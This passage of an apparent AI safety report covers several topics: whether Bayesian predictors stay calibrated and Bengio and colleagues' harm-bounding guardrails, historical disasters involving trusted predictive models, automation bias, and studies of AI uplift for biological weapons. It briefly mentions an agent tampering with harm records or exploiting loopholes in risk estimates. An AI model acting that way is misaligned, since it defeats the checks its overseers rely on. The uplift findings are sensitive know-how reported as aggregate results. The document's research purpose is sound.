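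A Bayesian predictor with the right prior and the right model of its own errors would not have this problem, because it would discount surprisingly good scores. If the true values have a variance of *v* and the errors have a variance of 1, the best estimate is the score multiplied by *v*/(*v* + 1). When all the candidates are worthless, *v* is 0 and the predictor should ignore the scores. A predictor that wrongly assumed *v* was 1 would only halve them, and would still overestimate the chosen candidate by about 1.6 on average.

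### Would a broad enough set of hypotheses solve the problem?

The most direct way to address misspecification is to include so many hypotheses that one of them must be true. Bengio and colleagues formally require this in their 2026 design. They argue that the requirement is reasonable because their hypotheses can use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. Such a predictor would soon assign very little probability to the hypothesis that the reactor's temperature has a standard deviation of 1 degree, because many of its other hypotheses would fit the data better.

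This is a strong reply to the toy examples, which leave out an obvious possibility, but a prior that includes the truth can still give it very little weight. Under a prior that halves a theory's probability for every extra bit of length, a true theory that is 100 bits longer than a false one starts out about 10^30 times less likely. It can catch up only if the data distinguish between the two. If two theories about a new chemical differ only in what happens after ten years of exposure, and nobody has been exposed for that long, their relative weights depend entirely on the prior. The predictor could then be confidently wrong about long-term exposure even though its model is not misspecified.

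A real system also has to work with a limited set of explanations and an imperfect network, so Bengio and colleagues propose wide safety margins and want the system to decline to answer when its uncertainty is large. Suppose the designers know the network's answers are usually within two percentage points of the posterior, and they want to allow only actions whose posterior probability of harm is below 5 per cent. They would then require the network's answer to be below 3 per cent. This margin protects against errors in the approximation, but not against a wrong posterior. In the reactor example, adding two percentage points to 0.00006 gives about 2 per cent, still far below the true 18 per cent. The system wouldn't decline to answer either, because its uncertainty would be small.

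### Listening to the most worried plausible theory

A more cautious approach is to look at the theories separately before averaging them. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) assume that one of the theories is correct, but that we don't know which. The highest estimate of the risk from any of the theories then can't be lower than the true risk. But some theories may be absurd, so only those that are plausible enough should be considered.

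Their simplest result assumes that observations are independent and come from one fixed process. They look for the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted probability of harm. After enough data, the true probability of harm is no higher than that theory predicts, if the true theory started with some weight. The result does not specify how much data is enough.

A second result drops the assumption of independence. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by posterior weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that theory and all those ranked above it. They then use the highest risk estimate among the theories they keep.

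For example, suppose three theories have weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 and give probabilities of 0.1, 1 and 60 per cent for an explosion. The weighted average is about 1.4 per cent. With α at 0.01, all three theories stay in the set, so the estimate is 60 per cent. With α at 0.05, the third theory drops out and the estimate falls to 1 per cent, below the average. The protection therefore depends heavily on α.

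The theorem guarantees that if α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the highest estimate in the set never falls below the true risk. If the true theory's prior was 0.25 and δ is 0.05, the guarantee holds for any α below 0.0125. But if the true theory takes 1,000 bits to write down and each bit halves its prior, α must be below about 5 × 10^−303. With α that small, the set could include a vast number of strange theories, some of which would probably predict disaster from ordinary actions.

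Bengio and colleagues saw the same trade-off in a small experiment. An agent chose among ten options with uncertain rewards, and the game ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything and explosions were frequent. With α close to 0, it blocked nearly every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. At intermediate values of α, the guardrail performed about as well as one that averaged the theories. The true theory was always among the hypotheses, so the experiment did not test misspecification.

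Even a guardrail that used the true risks could fail if its limit for each action was too high. Bengio and colleagues point out that an agent taking 25 actions, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing an explosion, has a 93 per cent chance of causing at least one.

If the true theory is missing, the harm bound is no longer justified. Bengio and colleagues note that, for independent data, the posterior will still usually concentrate on the theories closest to the truth. But those theories can all be wrong in the same way. In the reactor example, every theory has a spread of 1 degree. With plenty of data, even the highest probability that any plausible theory gives to a 4-degree day would be nearly 3,000 times too low. Bengio and colleagues suggest that future bounds might use partial explanations, so that no single theory would have to be right about everything.

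Records of harm can also mislead the predictor. One theory might predict when harm happens and another when somebody records it. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the evidence equally well. If an accident destroys the sensors and nobody records the deaths, the evidence will favour the theory about records. Bengio and colleagues suggest keeping both theories in the set and treating tampering with the records as a harm in itself. They leave open how to stop an agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimates.

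### What epistemic caution promises

In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues define a weaker property called epistemic caution. A predictor fails on a question at level ρ if the probability it gives is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from that same value. At a level of 0.02, for example, it fails if it gives a probability above 99 per cent when the posterior is below 98 per cent. Training produces an epistemically cautious predictor if the share of deployment questions on which it fails shrinks toward zero as computing power increases.

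The proof is short because Bengio and colleagues assume most of what it requires, namely that the predictor's answers get closer and closer to the posterior on the questions people will ask. A failure at level 0.02 requires a gap of more than one percentage point between the answer and the posterior, so failures must be rare once nearly all the gaps are smaller than that. The definition compares the predictor only with the posterior, so a predictor that exactly matched a posterior of 99.9 per cent for a false statement would count as perfectly cautious. So would the predictor that was nearly certain that the fair coin was biased.

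The guarantee is also an average over the questions that people are expected to ask. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that any predictor with finite training may be overconfident on some rare questions, and they recommend extra caution where safety is at stake. If a predictor is overconfident on one question in a million and people ask it a billion questions a day, it will make a thousand such errors a day. Most of them won't matter, but the average gives no extra weight to questions about pathogens or nuclear weapons. Those questions may also be the least like the training data.

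An operator's search can make rare failures common. Suppose a predictor confidently rates one in a million dangerous chemicals as safe, and an operator checks ten million dangerous chemicals to find one with that rating. The operator will find about ten. The predictor's record on everyone else's questions could still be excellent.

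## Past disasters and near-misses caused by trusted predictive models

Governments, engineers and investors acted on warnings and estimates from machines for decades before language models existed, and some of them were badly wrong. These cases provide some evidence of what happens when people rely on a predictor, which toy examples of how a predictor becomes overconfident can't show.

This section covers systems that had no goals of their own and only detected, estimated or classified something. In each case, people trusted the system enough to act, or nearly act, on its output, and harm or a serious danger of harm followed. A trading program that bankrupted its owner would not qualify, because its goal was to make money.

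### False alarms of nuclear war

On 9 November 1979, American warning screens falsely showed 1,400 Soviet ballistic missiles heading for North America, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The data came from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for attacks. They were easy to believe because the pattern matched an all-out strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* explains. The pattern also appeared at four command centres at once, so it did not look like a local fault. Bomber crews went to their planes and at least ten fighters took off.

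NORAD's warning computers showed a simulated missile attack as real because test data had entered the live system, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors. The alarm ended because the satellites and radars that would have detected real missiles showed no launches.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former head of the CIA, about a false alarm. A colleague woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, to report 250 Soviet missiles, and then called again to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other systems had detected nothing. The Archive dates these calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates them to the next alarm, in June 1980.

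*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report on an investigation by two senators, describes a false alarm in the early morning of 3 June 1980. A display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines, and more 18 seconds later. Bomber crews started their engines. NORAD constantly sent the command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip had replaced some of the zeros with twos.

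Officers at the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors showed no missiles, different command posts were receiving different numbers, and the numbers did not change as they would during an attack. The officers also had a lot of practice. From January 1979 to June 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences about odd readings and sensor changes, and another 147 about detections that might have been a threat.

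Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war, because people had judged the data correctly and only they could order a response. GAO officials told Congress that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions" (GAO, 1985). Both statements can be true, because no alarm had ever reached the final stage of the procedure, a conference that included the president, but forces had already reacted by starting bombers' engines. The Archive also cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who argued that the same fault could have been far more dangerous during a crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles that night.

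On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives sunlight as the likely cause. The sun, the satellite and an American missile field had lined up, so high clouds over Montana could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's sensors. The designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep out background light, but at that time of year it had the opposite effect.

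Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told the BBC (*Stanislav Petrov*, 2013) that the system gave the alert the "highest" level of reliability and that the rules required him to rely on the computer readouts. But operators of a separate detection system saw no missiles, and he did not believe that anyone would start a war with only five. He reported a malfunction, though he thought there was about a 50-50 chance that the alert was real.

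Petrov may not have been the last safeguard. Forden and colleagues think the system may have sent its warnings automatically to the general staff, who seem to have called him for more information. The country's top leaders would also have had to decide to launch, but they would have had about ten minutes to do so, and in 1983 many of them were expecting an American attack.

### The KGB's model of the balance of power

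Part of that fear came from a computer program that the KGB, the Soviet intelligence agency, began using in the late 1970s. It was called VRYAN, a Russian acronym for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The fullest public account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a once-secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government later declassified in part.

VRYAN combined 40,000 weighted pieces of military, economic and political data into a single number for Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. The KGB's experts thought the Soviet Union was safe at 60 and would have preferred 70. By 1984, the number had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security. The declassified text includes a claim that the Soviet Union would then have attacked first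 within a few weeks.

The number may have been roughly right. The Soviet economy was much weaker than the American one, and the advisory board thought that an accurate model would have shown Soviet forces to be highly vulnerable. The KGB's analysts went wrong by assuming that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever became superior enough. None of the 40,000 data points could test that assumption. The data also measured the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War, which was fought almost entirely without nuclear weapons.

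In November 1983, NATO practised releasing nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. The Soviet Union put its air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, which it had previously done only in real crises. The American officers in charge of the exercise noticed unusual Soviet activity but did not respond, which kept the two sides from reacting to each other. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board credited the officers' instinct, because nobody had told them what the Soviet leaders were thinking.

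How much VRYAN contributed to this is unclear. The model's reports went to the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, every month, but the board found no sign that military plans depended on them. Historians also still disagree about how great the danger was (National Security Archive, 2015). American intelligence agencies dismissed the Soviet fears as propaganda in their 1984 estimates, while the board concluded that the fears were real and that relations may have been "on a hair trigger". VRYAN is therefore a weaker case than the false alarms, but it most closely resembles asking a trusted predictor about an enemy's intentions.

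### Mortgage ratings and cod stocks

The false alarms lasted minutes. Models can also give false reassurance for years, and the two best-documented examples did far more actual harm.

Before 2008, banks packaged thousands of American home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. The agencies used statistical models to estimate how likely each security was to default. Standard & Poor's also rated collateralised debt obligations, which were often built from slices of other mortgage securities. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), it gave the top-rated ones a 0.12 per cent chance of defaulting within five years, but about 28 per cent defaulted, more than 200 times as many as predicted.

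The main problem was that mortgages tend to default together. Suppose a security loses money only if more than 20 of its 100 mortgages default, and each has a 10 per cent chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 1,200. Now suppose house prices fall across the country one time in five, and each mortgage then has a 30 per cent chance of defaulting. The rest of the time, the chance is 5 per cent. Each mortgage's average chance of defaulting is still 10 per cent, but the chance of a loss is now about 1 in 5.

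The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis for the US government, reported in 2011 that Moody's model gave little weight to a sharp nationwide fall in house prices. The data from recent decades contained no such fall. Investors trusted the ratings because the agencies had a long record of rating company bonds, and many funds could buy only securities with high ratings. In 2006 Moody's gave its top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day. It later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities that received that rating that year. By the time of the commission's report, about four million American families had lost their homes and households had lost nearly $11 trillion in wealth. Governments and central banks stopped the collapse by rescuing banks.

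The ratings were one of several causes. Lenders made reckless loans, banks borrowed too much, and the agencies earned more if they gave generous ratings. But investors would have bought far fewer of these securities without the top ratings.

The cod off Newfoundland had supported a fishery for almost five centuries. In 1977, Canada took control of the waters up to 200 nautical miles from its coast, and government scientists began estimating the size of the stock each year to advise ministers on catch limits. For about a decade, they reported that the stock was recovering well.

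Estimates of the cod stock relied partly on how many fish the offshore trawlers caught per hour. That rate could stay high while the stock shrank, because cod gather in dense shoals and crews were getting better at finding them. If half the cod disappear and the rest gather in half as many shoals, a trawler that can find a shoal will catch as many per hour as before. By the mid-1980s, inshore fishers, who waited for the cod to come to them, were complaining that their catches were shrinking.

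An independent panel led by Leslie Harris reported in 1990 that fishing had been killing cod at more than twice the intended rate. The scientists had found the problem a year earlier and advised a limit of 125,000 tonnes for 1989, but the fisheries minister allowed 235,000. In July 1992, with the stock close to collapse, the government closed the fishery. About 30,000 people lost their work, and Canada did not formally lift the moratorium until 2024. Some scientists think unusually cold water also killed many fish. The model still helped destroy the fishery without anyone intending harm, and ministers who had approved high limits for years were slow to lower them when the estimates changed.

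### The Crater model and the loss of *Columbia*

During the launch of the space shuttle *Columbia* on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing at about 500 miles per hour. Engineers had to decide whether the shuttle could return safely. They used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate the tiles that protect a shuttle from heat.

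As the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains, engineers had tested Crater on pieces of debris of up to 3 cubic inches. The analysis put the foam at about 1,200 cubic inches, or 400 times as large. In the formula, the predicted depth *p* depends on the projectile's length *L* and diameter *d* as

*p* ∝ (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d*,

multiplied by terms for its density and speed and the strength of the tile. If a piece of foam keeps its shape but has 400 times the volume, *L* and *d* each grow by a factor of 400^(1/3), or about 7.4, and so does the predicted depth. The formula gives this answer as readily as any other. It contains nothing to show that nobody has ever checked it at that size.

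Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick, which would have exposed the aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry. But Crater had usually overestimated the damage in small tests, so the engineers called it "conservative" and assumed that the real damage was less. They also noted that it did not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile. Both points were reasonable for small debris, but they did not justify confidence about a piece 400 times larger.

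The foam had hit the front edge of the wing, which is made of reinforced carbon, not tile. The engineers had assessed possible damage to the carbon with a similar formula, based on tests with small pieces of ice. On 1 February hot gas entered the wing through the damage, and the shuttle broke up, killing all seven astronauts. Investigators later found NASA's tools, including Crater, "inadequate" for judging debris damage (finding reproduced by Spaceflight Now).

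Crater was probably not decisive. Before any analysis began, senior managers had said there was no safety problem, and they turned down requests for photographs of the wing in orbit. A calibrated model would have helped the engineers argue their case, but they would still have had to persuade those managers.

### Classifying aircraft and families

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks and classifies objects in the sky and can fire at them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots appear to have hit nine Iraqi missiles, but they shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three crew members (Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*). A complete Patriot battery barely counts as goal-free, because it exists to destroy targets. The part relevant to this report is the classifier, which labelled friendly aircraft as missiles.

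In the British case, a Ministry of Defence inquiry found that the system had classified a Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules for this category were too broad, and the Tornado's identification signal was not getting through. The system's crew had about a minute to decide and believed they were under attack, so they fired.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, said in its report on the Patriot that even very rare failures mattered because the batteries observed so many friendly aircraft. SpaceNews reported that the panel also thought the batteries had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a larger part in choosing targets. However, the operators were not well prepared for that. They had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and an Army briefing said that some of the skills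 they needed to track other aircraft had "atrophied" (Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003)).

Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the panel called the problem "not exactly a surprise" and could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score applications for childcare benefits by the risk that they were wrong or fraudulent. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) says that the officials received no explanation of the scores, and that the model treated not being Dutch as a sign of higher risk. The country's data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

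The parliamentary report *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) examined what had happened to the families. Tens of thousands of families were affected, and many lost their savings, jobs or homes. Some parents who had made small mistakes, such as omitting a signature, had to repay all the money they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned in January 2021, after years of work by parents, lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament.

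The model was only part of this. Investigators also targeted whole groups of parents without it, and the courts accepted the all-or-nothing repayments for years. A less biased model would have spread the investigations more fairly, but the families it selected would have faced the same punishment.

A much less harmful case occurred in 2025, when West Midlands Police supported a decision to ban fans of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham. Their evidence mentioned an earlier match against West Ham that had never taken place, a mistake they could have found by checking a fixture list. In January 2026, the chief constable told MPs that the mistake had come from Microsoft Copilot. Copilot is a general AI assistant, not strictly a goal-free system.

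### Failures of the model and failures in reading it

| Case | What the system indicated | What was true | Harm | What stopped it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm of November 1979 | Mass missile attack | Test data in the live system | Forces on alert | Sensors showed no launches | Input |
| Alarms of June 1980 | Varying numbers of missiles | Faulty chip | Bomber engines started | Sensors and inconsistent data | Equipment |
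| Alarm of September 1983 | Five missiles, "highest" reliability | Probably sunlight on clouds | None known | An officer's doubts | Model |
| VRYAN | Soviet power at 45% of American | Perhaps roughly that | Soviet forces on alert | American officers did not react | Reading |
| Mortgage ratings | 0.12% of top-rated securities would default | About 28% did | Millions of homes lost | Government rescues | Model |
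| Newfoundland cod | A recovering stock | Severe overfishing | About 30,000 jobs lost | Closure of the fishery | Model, then reading |
| Crater | Damage deeper than the tiles | Fatal damage to the wing's edge | 7 deaths | Nothing | Both |
| Patriot | Incoming missiles | Friendly aircraft | 3 deaths | Nothing in time | Both |
| Dutch benefits | High risk of a wrong claim | Many honest claims | Tens of thousands of families | Public and parliamentary pressure | Both |

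Better models would have prevented some of these failures. If rating agencies had accurately estimated how often mortgages default together, they would not have given most of the securities their top rating. A satellite system that viewed the missile fields from two angles would not have mistaken sunlight for a launch. Forden and colleagues think the Soviet Union added a second viewpoint the following year for this reason.

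Better predictions would have helped much less with VRYAN. The KGB could have measured Soviet strength perfectly and still misjudged American intentions. In Canada, even after the estimate had improved, the minister set a limit nearly twice as high as the scientists advised.

In some cases, it is hard to separate the model's faults from its users' mistakes. Crater was at fault for giving a single depth with no range of uncertainty, and the engineers then adjusted that depth in the wrong direction. A good Bayesian predictor would have given a wide range for debris so far outside its data. It might even have produced the right warning, but managers could have dismissed that too. Improving calibration, the subject of "Whether Bayesian predictors stay calibrated when their models are wrong", therefore addresses only part of the danger.

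### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of looking for other evidence, or to follow it when other evidence shows it is wrong. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave students a simulated flying task. Some had a computer that usually pointed out important events, and others had only the instruments. When the computer failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it.

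Incorrect automated advice can mislead even experts. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists breast scans with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 per cent of the time when the suggested rating was right, but only about 46 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The least experienced fell from 80 to 20 per cent.

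Automation bias describes the behavior of the mortgage investors, who rarely examined the loans themselves, and the Patriot crews, who had a minute to decide. It does not describe that of the *Columbia* engineers, who wrongly distrusted an alarming answer, or the officers who several times refused to believe the nuclear alarms on their screens.

Those officers had some advantages. They had information from separate sensors, knew what a real attack should look like, and dealt with false readings almost every day. The consequences of being wrong were also obvious. A doctor at the end of a long day has fewer reasons to question a wrong rating.

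Institutions can remove some of these advantages without meaning to. Before June 1980, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command had to alert the bombers at any sign of an attack. After that, under most conditions, he first had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors. A future predictor that combined all the sensor data into one probability of attack would probably be more accurate than any single sensor, but an officer who saw only that probability would have nothing to compare it with.

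### What survivors can learn from their own history

None of these cases ended civilisation or killed millions of people. The financial crisis did the most harm, and economies recovered from it. The nuclear alarms came closest to causing mass death. These cases are evidence that people usually catch the errors of goal-free systems in time or can repair the damage afterwards.

The evidence about the worst outcomes is weaker than it looks. Four serious false alarms occurred on the dates in the table, one in 1979, two in 1980 and one in 1983. If each had carried a 10 per cent risk of nuclear war, the chance of avoiding war all four times would have been 0.9^4, or 66 per cent. If each had carried a 50 per cent risk, it would have been 6 per cent. Avoiding war four times is good evidence against a risk as high as 50 per cent, but very weak evidence against a risk of 10 per cent.

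American officers evaluated 147 possible threats in those 18 months. If each had carried a 2 per cent risk of war, the chance of avoiding war would have been about 5 per cent, so the average risk was almost certainly lower. But most of the threats were probably easy to dismiss, so the average is a poor guide to the risk from the few that weren't.

Survivorship bias also makes it hard to estimate the risk of nuclear war from past alarms. Imagine 1,000 copies of the world, each with four alarms, each carrying a 10 per cent risk of war. About 656 copies avoid war and 344 do not. If the wars leave survivors, historians in all 1,000 copies could hypothetically pool their records and work out the true risk. If the wars leave nobody, historians remain only in the 656 copies that avoided war, and they all find a history with no nuclear war. They would find the same thing if the risk had been 50 per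 cent, although there would be fewer of them.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper, and argued that it makes people underestimate the risk of disasters that would have prevented them from existing. The philosopher Teruji Thomas disagrees in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), arguing that survival is more likely if the risk was low and is therefore evidence of safety. The dispute matters most for human extinction. A nuclear war in 1983 would probably have left some people alive to write about it, so the fact that none happened is some evidence that the risk was low, though one run of history is weak evidence.

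Secrecy also distorts the history. Petrov said nothing in public for ten years. The Archive learned of another false alarm, which occurred on 28 May 1980, only from a declassified memo, and the alarm's details are still secret. Other false warnings may still be unknown, particularly on the Soviet side.

Selection can also make models look less reliable than they are, because inquiries examine disasters and not the millions of days on which a weather forecast, a credit model or a radar worked. These cases show that systems with no goals can help cause disasters and that the people relying on them may take years to notice the problem, but they can't show how often models fail.

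### Would better models make such disasters rarer?

The most hopeful response to this history is that the models were crude. Crater was a single equation, and the rating models gave too little weight to nationwide falls in house prices. A far more capable predictor would make fewer such mistakes and might find those in older models. Commercial flying supports this view. Automation has created new kinds of accident in which pilots misunderstand what the computer is doing, yet flying is much safer now than in the 1970s.

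People trust better models more, and often they are right to. Suppose a real nuclear attack would come once in 1,000 years and a warning system gives two false alarms a year. Only about one alarm in 2,000 is real, so sensible officers will assume that the latest one is false. If engineers reduce the false alarms to one every 100 years, about one alarm in 11 is real. Officers then have good reason to take each alarm very seriously, and few of them will ever have seen a false one.

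False alarms would be 200 times rarer, but the risk of accidental war would still rise if each one became more than 200 times as likely to start a war. That could happen if officers who used to check every alarm began launching on some without checking, or if governments used the system's good record to justify removing the checks. Keeping separate sensors and allowing time to check each alarm would prevent this.

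Airlines became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and manufacturers, pilots and regulators changed what they did. There were many crashes to learn from, and each killed hundreds of people at most. NORAD also learned from its false alarms. After 1979 it built a separate test centre for about $16 million, and after 1980 it changed the format of its test messages. It could make these improvements because nobody had acted irrevocably on the false alarms. An error that first appeared in a worldwide vaccination programme, or in a warning that leaders believed, might do most of its damage before anyone could learn from it.

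## How much a question-answering system adds to the ability to do mass harm

The disasters in the previous section were mostly accidents. A predictor could also contribute to a catastrophe by giving correct answers to someone who wanted to kill many people. How likely that is depends on uplift, meaning how much the answers add to what the person could already do. Most research on uplift concerns biological weapons, because a contagious disease can kill people the attacker never goes near.

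### Why small chances matter

Suppose 200 people a year try to commit mass murder with a biological weapon, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is 200 × 0.00001 = 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years. If AI raises each person's chance to 1 in 5,000, the expected number becomes 0.04 a year, or one every 25 years. Almost all of these people would still fail, and researchers who followed 100 of them would probably see no successes, with or without AI.

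These numbers are invented, and nobody can measure the real chance of success without helping people to make weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that running or publishing such studies could also break national security laws or the treaties that ban these weapons. Researchers therefore have to measure other things.

Tests of a model's knowledge measure how good its answers are, but not whether anyone can use them. Planning studies compare the plans people write with and without AI. Laboratory trials measure how often people complete harmless tasks that resemble some stages of making a weapon. None of these methods measures how many people try to make one, and the only clues to that number come from AI companies and security services.

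A 20-fold rise in the overall chance can come from much smaller rises at each stage. Someone with a 10 per cent chance of getting through each of five stages has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting through them all. Raising the chance at each stage to 18 per cent raises the overall chance to about 1 in 5,000. If AI helped with only two of the stages, the chance at each of those would have to rise to about 45 per cent to have the same effect.

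Intelligibberish's *AI Labs Grade Their Own Biorisk Homework* (2026) reports that biologists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute guessed that AI able to give expert-level help would raise the yearly probability of an AI-enabled biological catastrophe from 0.3 to 1.5 per cent.

### Tests on paper

The first studies found little uplift. In 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest of RAND asked 36 people, some of them experts, to plan a large biological attack. Compared with plans made with the internet alone, plans made with one language model scored slightly worse and plans made with another scored slightly better, but neither difference was statistically significant. The models were public versions that sometimes refused to help.

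OpenAI removed that obstacle in a study the same year by giving participants a research version of GPT-4 with weaker restrictions. It recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. Access to the model raised the accuracy of the biologists' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25. The differences were not statistically significant either, but they suggested that people who already knew some biology might gain more.

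By 2025 the results had changed. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic had small groups draft plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model without its safeguards scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. Anthropic had no definitive evidence that the model had crossed the company's danger threshold but could not rule it out, so it released the model with stricter safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes similar precautions by OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2025.

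The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI, has also found a large effect on written work. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), non-experts writing instructions for a virology procedure had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible version if they used AI rather than the internet alone. The chance of success rises by a smaller factor than the odds. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 20 to 80, and odds 4.7 times as high would mean a 54 per cent chance, or 2.7 times the original.

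Knowledge tests are the most directly relevant evidence about a goal-free predictor. The best known, the Virology Capabilities Test (Götting et al., 2025), asks about problems that come up in virology laboratories. Virologists correctly answered about 22 per cent of the questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 got about 44 per cent right. It outscored 94 per cent of the virologists, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. By April 2026, a pre-release model had scored above every human expert on knowledge tests run by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.

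An AI system may be able to answer a question correctly without its user getting the correct answer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested 57 biology novices on computer-based problems. Ten of them, with backgrounds such as English and philosophy, answered written questions over two months. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and mostly did one longer programming task each. In the headline result, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. The blog post *Novice Uplift?* objected that accuracy had risen only from about 5 to 17 per cent. (Those figures give a ratio of 3.4, so the headline presumably comes from a statistical model.) Novices with AI also did worse than the AI models did alone, so they were missing some of the help the models could have given.

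### The laboratory trial

The best test of whether this help carries over to practical work is a trial that the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on harmless tasks that stand in for parts of making a virus. A random half could use the leading language models, with the filters for dangerous questions switched off, while the other half had the internet but no AI. Nobody taught either group how to do the work.

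Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 27 and 12 per cent, but the actual rates were 5.2 and 6.6 per cent.

So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the sequence, the trial would have had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and they successfully grew cells about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues combined the results for all the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of completing a typical task by 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

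That range covers very different rates of attack. If AI multiplied the chance of success at each of the five imaginary stages by 1.42, the overall chance would be 5.8 times as high, and the expected rate of attacks would rise from once in 500 years to once in 87. If the multiplier were 2.62, the rate would be about once in four years. At 0.74, AI would make attacks rarer, because bad advice would waste attackers' time. The real effect probably varies by stage, and the trial tested only some of the stages.

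AISI gives a more worrying account of its own laboratory work, reporting that novices with a language model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues looked for the same pattern in the cell-growing task and did not find it. The Active Site trial deserves more weight because AISI has published less detail. The trial's main weakness is that its models are now more than a year old.

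### Do skill and materials still stand in the way?

Many biologists think the hard part of laboratory work is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily learn from text. The Active Site trial seems to support them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video shows what the hands are doing.

However, some of the failures came from faulty plans rather than a lack of practical skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. One task began with a planning step that participants could do entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having got this step right. Only 12 of them (21 per cent) completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But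 Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had gone into the laboratory with a plan that could work, so the success rate at the practical stage could have been as high as 41 per cent.

The models often gave wrong advice on the planning step, and models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan, and 41 per cent of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because those who planned well may also have been better in the laboratory, but it still suggests that a repeat of the trial would find more uplift.

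*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills. The paper is right that inexperience is a poor safeguard for a government to rely on, since people can gain experience. In the Active Site trial, 69 per cent of the people with AI and 55 per cent of those without it learned to grow cells, a basic skill that the researchers had expected to be difficult. But nearly everyone in both groups failed to complete the main sequence.

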